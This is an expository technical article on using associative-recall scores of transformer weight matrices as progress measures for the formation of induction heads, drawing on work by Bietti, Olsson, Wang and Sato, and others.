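# Associative recall scores of weight matrices as progress measures for induction heads

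## Induction heads, stored associations and sudden learning

An induction head is a mechanism inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. When the current word has occurred before in a text, the induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the word that came right after it. For example, if a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found these heads in small two-layer transformers. They named them after inductive reasoning because the heads follow the rule that if B came after A last time, B will probably come after A again. The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so it also works on names and phrases that were not in the training data.

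Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form within a short window of training rather than gradually, and that the model's performance jumps in the same window. The circuit consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which a researcher can inspect at any moment. The weights may change in a recognisable way before the jump, which would give researchers a warning of it.

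### One sequence, step by step

A transformer operates on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of $N$ entries. Given the tokens C A B D A, it assigns each vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. Induction favours B, because B followed the earlier A.

Each token enters the network as a vector of $d$ numbers called its embedding, written $w_E(A)$ for token A. Because order matters, the network adds a second vector $p_t$ that depends only on the position $t$. The third token, B, therefore starts as $w_E(B) + p_3$. Each layer then adds its output to this running sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. What a layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them subtracts it.

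Attention heads move information from one position to another, and each head does so with four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position into a query. The key matrix $W_K$ turns the vector at each position so far, the current one included, into a key. The dot product of query and key gives that position a score. A function called the softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive weights that sum to one; a clear winner takes nearly all the weight. The value matrix $W_V$ picks out what to carry from each position, the head averages these values by weight, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the average into the residual stream. With $x_s$ for the vector at position $s$, the head adds

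$$x'_t = W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\,x_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(x_s^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_t)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(x_r^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_t)}.$$

The first two matrices determine where the head attends, and the last two determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these functions are separate. This separation makes it sensible to examine an induction circuit one matrix at a time.

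In the first layer sits a previous-token head. It matches positions and ignores content: the query from $p_t$ fits the key from $p_{t-1}$. At position 3, where B stands, it puts its weight on position 2 and brings A across. The copy does not arrive as $w_E(A)$, however. It has passed through the head's value and output matrices and arrives as a different vector,

$$w_1(A) = W_O^1 W_V^1\, w_E(A),$$

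where the superscript gives the layer. Later layers can therefore tell "this token is A" apart from "the token before this one was A". Position 3 now holds $w_E(B) + p_3 + w_1(A)$. By the same process D at position 4 receives a mark for B, and the second A, at position 5, receives a mark for D. (Position 1 has no predecessor, so the head there can attend only to itself and C gets a mark for C, which does no harm in this sequence.)

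The induction head proper is in the second layer. At position 5 its query comes from $w_E(A)$, and its key matrix pairs $w_E(A)$ with $w_1(A)$. Only position 3 contains $w_1(A)$, one place to the right of the earlier A, so the head attends to B rather than to that A. The value and output matrices then add B's output embedding, $w_U(B)$, to the vector at position 5. The network computes the logits by taking the dot product of this vector with the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities. The added $w_U(B)$ raises B's logit, which makes B a more likely continuation.

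Olsson and colleagues explain that a single layer cannot perform induction because a head computes its score from the token it looks at and the token it looks from, whereas induction needs a score that depends on the token *before* the one it looks at. An earlier head must therefore supply that information. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) compared one- and two-layer transformers on synthetic sequences in which certain "trigger" tokens have a fixed successor within each sequence but a new one in the next, so a model can predict the successor only from context. A two-layer transformer predicted the successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

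Training starts from random weights and lowers a loss. The loss here is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Training progress is usually measured by the loss, which reflects changes inside the network only if they affect the final probabilities.

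### How a matrix stores pairs

Every step of the example relied on a matrix that links one vector to another: a position to the position before it, a token to the mark it leaves on its successor, a carried token to its output embedding. Bietti and colleagues take this literally and treat the weight matrices as associative memories. An associative memory stores a list $\mathcal{M}$ of input-output pairs as a sum of outer products,

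$$W = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} v_j u_i^\top,$$

where $v_j u_i^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the $r$-th number of $v_j$ times the $c$-th number of $u_i$. To look something up, multiply by one of the stored inputs:

$$W u_k = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} v_j\,(u_i^\top u_k).$$

If the inputs all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the bracket equals 1 for $i = k$ and 0 otherwise, so the output is exactly the partner of $u_k$.

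However, a space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ perpendicular vectors. Bietti and colleagues mostly use $d = 128$, with 65 tokens and sequences of 256 positions. About 450 different vectors must fit in those 128 dimensions, counting the token embeddings, the output embeddings, the positions and the marks from the first layer.

Random vectors get around this because there can be many more than $d$ of them, but they are only nearly perpendicular. If every number in every vector is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/d$, the product of a vector with itself is close to 1. The product of two different vectors is a sum of $d$ small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, leaving a total of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.09 for $d = 128$.

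Pairs stored in the same matrix interfere with each other, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose a matrix with $d = 128$ stores 65 pairs, each input with its own output. Test it by computing $v^\top W u$ for one input $u$ and each possible output $v$. The correct output scores about 1. A wrong output's score combines two terms of about 0.09 each, one from its overlap with the correct output and one from the overlap between the inputs paired with those two outputs, and some sixty products of two overlaps, each around 0.008. Treated as independent noise, these terms add up to about 0.14. The correct output therefore nearly always scores highest, though its lead shrinks as the matrix stores more pairs or as $d$ gets smaller. Bietti and colleagues do not work out the exact capacity and assume that $d$ is large enough. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer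 from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, use a retrieval signal-to-noise ratio to study how much a transformer can remember, and how well.

The vectors that reach a matrix inside a transformer are usually sums, like the three vectors added together at position 3 in the example. Because matrix multiplication is linear, $W$ acts on each part separately, and a part that matches no stored input comes out as faint noise. The second-layer key matrix can therefore respond to $w_1(A)$ with little interference from the token and position vectors added to it. But linearity also prevents a matrix from giving a *combination* of two inputs its own output, since it can only return the sum of its outputs for each.

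To see the memories plainly, Bietti and colleagues strip the transformer down. They set both query matrices to the identity, which leaves the matching to the key matrices alone. They also keep the embeddings, the first layer's value and output matrices and the second layer's value matrix at their random starting values throughout. That is less drastic than it sounds. A random matrix sends each embedding to a fresh vector that is nearly perpendicular to all the others, and a fresh vector is all that a mark like $w_1(A)$ needs to be. Three matrices are left for the attention layers to learn, and the circuit works if they equal

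$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, w_1(k)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2 w_E(k)\big)^\top,$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence and $Q$ is the set of tokens that can serve as triggers. The first matrix makes the previous-token head, the second matches a token to its own mark, and the third turns the carried token into a higher logit for that same token. The pairs inside these sums are the circuit's target associations.

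It is one thing to write such matrices down and another for training to find them. In the simplest case, a single matrix $W$ between fixed embeddings, Bietti and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\hat{p}(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z))\; w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\big],$$

with $\hat{p}$ for the probability that the network gives to token $k$ after token $z$, and $p$ for the true one. This is again a sum of outer products. Each step of gradient descent strengthens the pairs that the network underrates and weakens those it overrates, so trained matrices of this form are what one should expect. The full circuit is harder, since the three matrices learn at the same time and what one of them can learn depends on the state of the others.

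### The abrupt change

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training using saved snapshots. They measured learning from context as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, because a model that uses earlier tokens well should predict the 500th token better than the 50th.

The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) for most of the early snapshots. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The plateau was about the same height across model sizes, which is odd because most things in machine learning improve with size. For the large models, the rise happened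 perhaps 1 or 2% of the way into training.

Olsson and colleagues scored heads by their attention patterns, and by that score induction heads formed in exactly this window. The training loss also has a bump there, where it falls visibly faster, and this is the only place where the curve is not convex. Learning induction visibly changed the loss, even though the loss averages over so many tokens that learning most individual skills, such as arithmetic, would not. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models after the change were much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that the paragraph repeats. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Mrs" had twice preceded "Dursley", which is the kind of error an induction head should cause.

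Co-occurrence alone is weak evidence that the heads cause the jump, but Olsson and colleagues also compared architectures and removed heads. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, never showed the jump. In a modified architecture, each key could mix in the preceding token's key, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational, and a broader change may cause both the jump and the formation of the heads. For example, the network might be learning to combine layers for the first time.

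Another of their caveats matters more for early warning: the large models had only 15 checkpoints. With checkpoints that sparse, a measure that moved somewhat before the loss would appear to move at the same time.

### Progress measures

A network can make progress while its loss is flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a task in which the input is a string of $n$ random signs, the label is the product of $k$ of them, and the network has to find out which $k$. The product of any other set of signs is uncorrelated with the label, so a nearly correct choice predicts no better than chance. Networks stayed near chance for a long time and then solved the task quickly. Their weights drifted towards the right signs throughout the plateau, and the drift was visible even in a crude statistic, the largest change in any single weight since the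 start of training. Random search does not explain the delay, because it would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million trials did.

Barak and colleagues defined a progress measure as a number computed from the state of training, chiefly the weights, that predicts the time until the network succeeds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used the term slightly differently, for a metric that comes before the sudden change, has a causal link to it and varies more smoothly. In a looser sense that covers both, a progress measure tracks the growth of a capability during training, ideally while loss and accuracy are still flat. This sense does not require the measure to predict when the jump will come, which is harder.

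Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It soon memorised its training examples but began to answer new ones correctly only much later, at around 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. They analysed the finished network and found that it adds by rotating around a circle at five particular frequencies. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and computed the loss using only those frequencies. This restricted loss began to fall somewhere between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary training and test losses were both flat, which showed that the circuit was forming before test performance improved. But the five frequencies came from the finished network, so nobody could have computed the measure during training, and Nanda and colleagues say they had no way to predict when the transition would happen. According to the survey *Understanding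 AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and apply it to earlier checkpoints, and grokking remains the setting with the most complete demonstration.

Progress on the induction circuit can be measured without hindsight, at least in the simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues, where the embeddings never change and the target associations are therefore known before training starts. A matrix's recall score at a given checkpoint is the fraction of its target pairs that it already gets right. In an idealised setting, Bietti and colleagues show that one matrix can reach a high score while the loss is still flat. They derive that a single gradient step is enough to store the correct associations in the second layer's output matrix, but the network's predictions remain close to random because attention is still spread evenly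 over the context and nothing singles out the right token. A matrix can therefore hold all its pairs while the two key matrices hold none of theirs, and its score is then a poor guide to how soon the sudden improvement will come.

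## How the recall score is computed

A matrix's target associations depend on the training task and how the network is built. Bietti and colleagues chose an artificial task that induction helps solve, and a transformer simple enough that a researcher can work out these associations by hand.

### The trigger-token task

The task begins with a bigram model, a table of the probability of each token given the token before it. Bietti and colleagues estimated theirs from Tiny Shakespeare, a small file of Shakespeare's plays often used to train toy models. They used single characters as tokens, and the file contains 65 different ones, including capitals, punctuation, the space and the line break.

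Text generated from this table reproduces the letter-pair frequencies of English and has no other structure. Only the current character helps predict the next one, so a network gains nothing by looking further back. Wang and Sato (2024) point out in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* that pure bigram text often lacks consistent repeated patterns, which keeps an induction head from emerging.

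Trigger tokens supply the repeated patterns. For each sequence there are $K$ triggers $q_1, \dots, q_K$, and each trigger $q_k$ receives a successor $o_k$ that holds for that sequence only. With $\pi_b(j \mid i)$ for the entry in the bigram table, the probability that token $j$ follows token $i$ becomes

$$p(j \mid i) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(j \mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger,} \\ 1 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j = o_k, \\ 0 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j \neq o_k. \end{cases}$$

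If "a" is a trigger, "m" might follow every "a" in one sequence and a question mark might follow every "a" in the next. In most of their experiments, Bietti and colleagues draw the successors uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so over many sequences an "a" doesn't help predict what comes next. At the first "a" in a sequence, the network can only guess, with a 1 in 65 chance of being right. From the second "a" onwards, an induction head can find the answer earlier in the sequence. Wang and Sato compare this to a text about machine learning, where "network" keeps following "neural".

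The task has two versions. In the easier one, the triggers are always the same few frequent characters and only their successors change. In the harder one, Bietti and colleagues also draw new triggers for every sequence, with common characters more likely to be chosen, so the network has to infer from the context which characters are triggers. The set $Q$ of possible triggers contains $K$ characters in the easier version and all 65 in the harder one. $Q$ affects the score because it determines which pairs one of the matrices has to store.

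### What training can change

The simplified model has two attention layers with one head each. Most of the model stays frozen. In the attention layers, training updates only the two key matrices, $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$, and the second layer's output matrix, $W_O^2$. With $d = 128$, each of these matrices has 16,384 adjustable numbers.

Training also changes a fourth matrix, $W_F$, which replaces the feed-forward network that follows the attention heads in an ordinary transformer. $W_F$ can store the bigram table and is not part of the induction circuit. Recall would be a poor measure of it because many characters can follow an "h", and no single one is the correct partner. Bietti and colleagues instead compare the distribution that $W_F$ produces for each character with the true distribution.

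Freezing so much is convenient for theory and makes the measurement cleaner. A matrix's input vectors and the output vectors it should produce are the same at step 10 as at step 10,000, so the score can change between two checkpoints only if the matrix has changed. When a model learns its embeddings, as ordinary language models do, the inputs and outputs also change during training.

### Which pairs each matrix must hold

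The target associations follow from writing out what each head computes. Since the query matrix is the identity, the attention score that position $s$ receives from the current position $t$ is $x_t^\top W_K x_s$. In the first layer each vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector, so with $z_t$ for the token at position $t$ the score splits into four terms:

$$x_t^\top W_K^1 x_s = p_t^\top W_K^1 p_s + p_t^\top W_K^1 w_E(z_s) + w_E(z_t)^\top W_K^1 p_s + w_E(z_t)^\top W_K^1 w_E(z_s).$$

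A previous-token head needs a high score at $s = t-1$ whatever the two tokens are. Only the term $p_t^\top W_K^1 p_s$ can provide this, because the other terms change with the text. This term is large at $s = t-1$ if $W_K^1$ maps $p_{t-1}$ to $p_t$. The matrix must therefore link each position to the next, giving 255 pairs for sequences of 256 tokens. The head attends from $t$ back to $t-1$, but the matrix maps in the opposite direction because it acts on the vector at the earlier position.

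By the second layer, a working previous-token head has added the mark $w_1(z_{s-1})$ to the vector at position $s$. This vector now has three parts, as does the vector at the current position, and the attention score splits into nine terms. The one that matters for induction is

$$w_E(z_t)^\top W_K^2\, w_1(z_{s-1}),$$

which should be large when the token before position $s$ is the same as the current token. So $W_K^2$ must turn the mark of a trigger $k$ into the embedding of $k$. Only triggers need such a pair. For any other character, what followed it earlier in the sequence is no better a guide than the bigram table.

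Once the head attends to the right position, it copies $W_V^2 w_E(z_s)$ to the current one, along with the transformed position vector and mark. The token term adds $w_U(j)^\top W_O^2 W_V^2 w_E(z_s)$ to the logit of token $j$. This should be largest for $j = z_s$, so $W_O^2$ must map each token's value vector to that token's output embedding. Here the list covers the whole vocabulary, because any character can follow a trigger.

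| Matrix | Input | Correct output | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_K^1$ | position $p_{t-1}$ | position $p_t$ | 255 |
| $W_K^2$ | mark $w_1(k)$ of a possible trigger | embedding $w_E(k)$ | $K$ with fixed triggers, 65 with varying ones |
| $W_O^2$ | value vector $W_V^2 w_E(k)$ | output embedding $w_U(k)$ | 65 |

### The formula

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the list of target associations for a matrix $W$, $u_i$ the input vectors and $v_j$ the output vectors. The recall score is

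$$R(W) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j'}\; v_{j'}^\top W u_i = j\Big].$$

The expression $v_{j'}^\top W u_i$ is the score of candidate $j'$ for input $i$, and the $\arg\max$ picks the candidate with the highest score. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if that candidate is correct and 0 otherwise. Averaging these values over the $|\mathcal{M}|$ pairs gives the recall score, a fraction between 0 and 1.

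The same criterion is common in the theory of associative memories. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) call it top-1 retrieval in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. It is more lenient than the older requirement, used for the Hopfield networks of the 1980s, that the memory reproduce the stored vector itself. The output $W u_i$ can be noisy and far too short and still count as correct, as long as its inner product with the right partner is larger than with any other candidate.

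### A worked example

Suppose a matrix has three target pairs, in which each of the tokens A, B and C should return itself, and the products $v_{j'}^\top W u_i$ at some checkpoint are as follows.

| Input | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | A | yes |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A | no |
| C | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | C | yes |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal, and two of the three are the largest number in their row, so $R = 2/3$.

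The margin is the score of the correct output minus the highest score of any wrong output. It is 0.2 for A, −0.2 for B and 0.01 for C. Recall is the fraction of margins above zero, so C counts as much as A even though its margin is twenty times smaller. Raising the 0.3 in the top row to 3 would not change recall, but raising the score of B in the last row from 0.05 to 0.07 would lower it from 2/3 to 1/3.

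Multiplying the matrix by 100 makes every score 100 times larger but keeps the order within each row, so recall is still 2/3. The softmax probabilities, however, change a lot. Before the multiplication, the correct answers for A, B and C have probabilities of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.34, close to guessing among three. Afterwards, the probability is almost exactly 1 for A and 0.73 for C, but about two in a billion for B, because a wrong answer now scores much higher in its row.

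The ideal matrices of the simplified model show the same thing at full size. Their recall is 1 by construction, at least while interference between pairs is small. But each pair enters the sum with strength 1, so in the first layer the correct position gets an attention score of about 1 and the others get about 0. Wang and Sato calculate that the attention from position $t$ to the preceding token is then $e/(t + e - 1)$, or about 1% at position 256. They also define a stronger version of the circuit with a multiplier in front of each matrix. A multiplier of 10 on $W_K^1$ raises the attention to almost 99% by the same formula but doesn't change recall.

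A near miss also counts as a failure in the recall score. In the middle row, B comes second out of three, which counts the same as coming last out of 65. Barnfield and colleagues study a softer criterion, the Tail-Average Margin, which compares the correct score with the average of the $k$ strongest competitors. If the correct score is higher than this average, the correct answer must be among the top $k$. The converse does not hold. In the middle row with $k = 2$, B is in the top two, but its score of 0.2 is below the average of A and C, which is 0.25. Barnfield and colleagues argue that such partial ranking information is useful when later layers refine the output of a memory. That could apply to the output matrix of an induction head in a deep model, but in the simplified transformer very little comes after this matrix.

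### Rows and columns

Recall can also be computed by finding the largest number in each column of the table. In all three columns, that number is in row B, so only column B is correct and recall falls to 1/3.

For the output matrix, reading along the rows is clearly right, because the head has brought one token across, the rows hold the logits of the possible next tokens, and the final softmax compares those logits. For the key matrices, the softmax compares earlier positions with each other, because a head attends from one current position to many earlier ones. In the formula of Bietti and colleagues, however, the earlier position is the input $u_i$, and the candidates are the possible *current* positions. Their score for $W_K^1$ therefore shows which current position best matches each earlier one. Attention depends on which earlier position best matches a given current one, and finding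 that requires reading down the columns.

Wang and Sato use the same recall metric but write it for $W_K^1$ in this other direction, fixing the current position $t$ and checking whether $t-1$ scores highest:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{t'}\; p_{t'}^\top W_K^1\, p_t = t-1\Big].$$

The formula only works if the matrix is transposed. The ideal matrix is constructed as $W_K^1 = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$, which makes the product $p_{t-1}^\top W_K^1\, p_t$ close to zero. The sum also has $T-1$ terms but is divided by $T$, so a perfect matrix would score 255/256 when $T = 256$.

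For a finished circuit, it makes little difference whether each correct score is compared with the rest of its row or its column, because a correct score well above everything else in its row will usually also be the highest in its column. In a half-trained matrix, some inputs may produce larger scores overall than others, as B does in the example, and the two comparisons then give different results. Two researchers could therefore correctly report different recall for the same checkpoint at the stage of training when a progress measure is most useful.

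Wang and Sato also adapt the score to a transformer with relative positions, where the key contains a vector $r_{-i}$ for "$i$ places back" rather than one for each absolute position. Recall is then computed over the tokens in $Q$ instead of the 255 position pairs, as the fraction of tokens for which $r_{-1}$ scores higher than every other offset. In their experiments, with training sequences of 256 tokens, the matrix with relative positions stored over 90% of its targets, while the one with absolute positions missed most of the pairs beyond position 128. Because recall is an average, a score of about one half might mean that half the pairs are missing at random or that the head works in the first half of every sequence and fails in the second. Bietti and colleagues also show full tables of scores for trained matrices, where such a pattern is visible.

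The average is also unweighted, so a pair for the letter "e" counts as much as one for the dollar sign, which hardly ever occurs in Shakespeare. The training loss averages over the text that the network sees, so tokens that are common in that text dominate it.

### Chance and the choice of candidates

A random matrix gets some pairs right by chance. If there are $n$ candidates and each is the correct answer for exactly one input, the expected recall of a matrix with independent Gaussian entries is $1/n$. This holds even if some candidate vectors are longer than others and therefore score highest more often. The candidates' probabilities of scoring highest sum to one, so a longer vector's better chance on its own pair is offset by worse chances on the other pairs.

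Chance recall is 1.5% for $W_O^2$, with 65 candidates, and 0.4% for $W_K^1$, with 256 positions. For a matrix of zeros, all candidates tie, so its recall is zero if the correct output must score higher than every other candidate. Common numerical software breaks ties by returning the first candidate, which would make exactly one pair correct.

*Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) illustrates how the set of candidate answers determines the baseline, although it measures recall from a model's answers and not from its weights. Its task has 32 pairings, and only values that occur in the current episode count as possible answers, so chance accuracy is 1/32, or 0.031. A model has to exceed three times chance, 0.094, to count as having learned recall. The transformer in the main comparison averaged 0.028 after 20,000 training steps even though its training loss had fallen, while a model that writes the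 pairs into a matrix reached 0.9995. If the candidates had been a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, 0.028 would have been well above chance.

Three times chance would also be a sensible threshold for $W_O^2$. A random matrix gets one of the 65 pairs right on average, and the probability that it gets more than three right is about 2%. With fixed triggers, $W_K^2$ is harder to judge. If there are five triggers and only these serve as candidates, chance is 20%, the score moves in steps of 20 points, and a random matrix reaches 60% or more about once in 17 tries. A rise from 20% to 60% at a single checkpoint would therefore be weak evidence that the matrix has learned anything.

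Using all 65 characters as candidates lowers chance to 1.5% and changes what counts as an error. Suppose the mark of "a" matches the embedding of "a" better than that of any other trigger, but matches the embedding of "x", which is not a trigger, better still. If only triggers are candidates, the pair counts as correct. In the network, however, the second-layer head would attend to the successor of "a" whenever it reached an "x", and would push up the wrong prediction. The score counts this as an error when all characters are candidates. With triggers alone, it measures only whether the matrix can tell the triggers apart. Either choice may be reasonable, but curves computed with different candidate sets should not be plotted on the same axis.

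Causal attention raises a similar issue for positions. A head can attend only to the current position and earlier ones, so a score that runs over earlier positions, as in Wang and Sato's version, could leave out future positions as candidates. Position 2 would then have two candidates, and position 256 would have 256. This raises average chance over the sequence from 0.4% to about 2%, mostly because guessing is easy at the first few positions.

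### Whether a perfect score is possible

A recall below 1 could mean that training has not finished or that the matrix is too small for its list. Barnfield and colleagues found that for $n$ pairs of independent random Gaussian vectors, as $n$ and $d$ grow large, some $d \times d$ matrix gets every pair right if $d^2$ is greater than $2n \log n$, and no matrix does if it is smaller. The logarithm appears because the correct score, which is about 1, has to exceed every wrong score. A typical wrong score has a size of about $\sqrt{n}/d$, but the largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ times bigger.

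By this formula, storing the 65 pairs of $W_O^2$ requires a $d of about 23, and storing the 255 pairs of $W_K^1$ requires about 53. The simplified model's 128 dimensions would be enough for more than a thousand pairs. Even the plain sum of outer products should work. Barnfield and colleagues prove that it succeeds once $d^2$ exceeds $8n \log n$, which gives a $d$ of about 47 for the tokens and 106 for the positions. These are estimates, since the theorem describes very large matrices and assumes that inputs and outputs are independent, while $W_K^1$ uses the same position vectors for both. Still, there is enough spare capacity that if one of these matrices stays well below a recall of 1, the reason is probably what it learned rather than a lack of capacity.

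Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, arrive at the same limit by a different method and also examine how the best matrices reach it. The plain sum of outer products gives correct scores that vary widely, so some fall below a competitor. The best matrices instead lift each correct score just above the level of the strongest competitors. A matrix near the limit can therefore have a recall of 1 even though all its margins are small. Giorlandino et al. also trained matrices of restricted rank, which matters because attention heads in ordinary models work in fewer dimensions than the residual stream. The limit on $n \log n / d^2$ falls from 0.50 to 0.46 when the rank is half of $d$, and to 0.31 when it is a quarter of $d$.

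### Scoring without any text

The recall formula uses a weight matrix and two lists of vectors, but no token sequences. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix $U$ and the candidates are the columns of $V$, the product $V^\top W U$ contains the score of every candidate for every input. Computing this product takes about 1.6 million multiplications for $W_O^2$ and about 13 million for $W_K^1$. A laptop can do either in a fraction of a second, so it is practical to compute all three recall scores at every training step.

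Recall has no sampling noise, so it is the same each time it is computed for the same checkpoint. Accuracy depends somewhat on which test sequences are used, and an attention pattern exists only for a particular text. Recall does depend on prior knowledge of the data, which is used to list the targets. Listing the pairs for $W_K^2$ requires knowing that triggers exist and which characters can be triggers.

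Because recall is computed without text, it tests each pair in isolation. In the first layer it covers only one of the four terms in the attention score. If the term that compares token embeddings with each other grew large, the head would attend to whichever earlier tokens scored highest on that term instead of the previous token, but $W_K^1$ could still have a recall of 1. In the second layer recall leaves out eight of the nine terms.

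The score also uses cleaner inputs than the network may be producing at the time. For $W_K^2$, it uses the mark $w_1(k)$ at full strength, as a perfect previous-token head would supply it. Early in training, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly, so the vector at position 100 contains a mixture of the marks of all the tokens so far, including only about a hundredth of the preceding token's full mark. $W_K^2$ may be able to identify every trigger from a clean mark long before the first layer produces one.

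## What the recall curves show during training

Bietti and colleagues computed recall throughout training on the trigger-token task. The output matrix $W_O^2$ learns its pairs first, followed by the second-layer key matrix $W_K^2$ and then the first-layer key matrix $W_K^1$, which starts with the earliest positions in the sequence. Only the output matrix's recall clearly rises before the network's accuracy on triggers does. Accuracy climbs while the two key matrices are still learning, and Bietti and colleagues do not measure a delay between the key matrices' recall and accuracy.

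### The training runs

Bietti and colleagues trained the simplified transformer, again with a vocabulary of 65 characters and a width of 128, by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from the current batch alone. Each step used a batch of 512 new sequences of 256 characters, or about 131,000 characters. They added momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each update into the next, and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The learning rate stayed constant within a run but was 0.2 in some experiments and 1 in others, so step counts from the two groups are not comparable.

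Each loss and accuracy value was computed on a batch of new sequences before the network trained on it. The network had no fixed training set to memorise, unlike in the grokking experiments, so a flat accuracy curve means that it could not yet do the task on any data.

In-context accuracy counts only the predictions made right after a trigger, starting from the trigger's second occurrence. In-context loss is the average loss on the same predictions. A network that gives all 65 characters equal probability has an in-context loss of $\ln 65$, or 4.2 nats. Bietti and colleagues also report a global loss, averaged over the predictions after ordinary characters.

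### Freezing matrices for 300 steps

In their first experiments, Bietti and colleagues isolated the induction circuit by removing the feed-forward matrix $W_F$ and training only on the predictions that count towards in-context accuracy. The network therefore had only induction to learn and could in principle get every answer right. Each sequence had five randomly drawn triggers. In each of four runs, they froze one or two matrices at their random initial values for 300 steps, then unfroze them and continued training to step 1,000.

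| Frozen until step 300 | Free from the start | What happened before the release |
|---|---|---|
| $W_O^2$ | $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ | Neither key matrix learned its pairs |
| $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ | $W_O^2$ | $W_O^2$ learned its pairs, but accuracy stayed poor |
| $W_K^2$ | $W_O^2$ and $W_K^1$ | $W_K^1$ learned with more difficulty than $W_K^2$ did in the run below |
| $W_K^1$ | $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ | $W_K^2$ learned more easily than $W_K^1$ did in the run above |

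With the output matrix $W_O^2$ frozen, the key matrices made no progress in 300 steps on 39 million characters, which shows that their learning depends on $W_O^2$. $W_O^2$ does not depend on the key matrices, since it learned its pairs while both were still random, as the analysis of a single gradient step had suggested.

This second run is the clearest case of recall rising before accuracy, but the gap lasted 300 steps because Bietti and colleagues froze the key matrices for 300 steps. If they had frozen them for 3,000, the output matrix would presumably have kept its high recall while accuracy stayed poor for ten times as long. We therefore can't use the length of this gap to estimate how much warning the score would normally give.

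The output matrix needs very little training. When Bietti and colleagues trained it alone, in separate runs at widths from 32 to 1,024, its recall got close to 1. With a tuned learning rate, a width of 128 was enough to learn it in a few steps, and wider networks learned faster. Training this matrix alone is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Bietti and colleagues suspect that a larger width also makes the problem better conditioned.

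They also estimated how much text it takes to give the matrix a usable signal. When attention is spread evenly, the second-layer head outputs the average of the value vectors of all characters so far. They averaged these outputs over the cases in which the correct successor was a given character, subtracted the overall average, and checked whether the result matched that character's value vector better than any other character's. A few batches of 8,192 characters each were enough. One ordinary training step contains sixteen times as many characters as one of these batches, which would explain why the recall of $W_O^2$ rises above chance almost immediately.

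The evidence on the order of the two key matrices is weaker. Bietti and colleagues infer that $W_K^2$ is learned before $W_K^1$ because it learns more easily when the other is frozen. They add that learning both together seems to help, perhaps because progress in each layer improves the training signal for the other. But none of the four runs trains all three matrices from the start, so they can't be compared with an undisturbed run on this loss. The two scores also differ in difficulty because $W_K^1$ has to store 255 pairs and $W_K^2$ only 65, and most of the 255 concern positions that matter little for the task.

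### Early and late positions

Bietti and colleagues plotted the recall of $W_K^1$ twice, once over all positions and once over those before position 64. Recall over the early positions rose much faster.

They explain the gap by the position of each trigger's first occurrence. The network can find the successor if the previous-token head works at that position, even if it fails elsewhere. Since the first occurrence usually comes early, most of the gradient goes to early positions.

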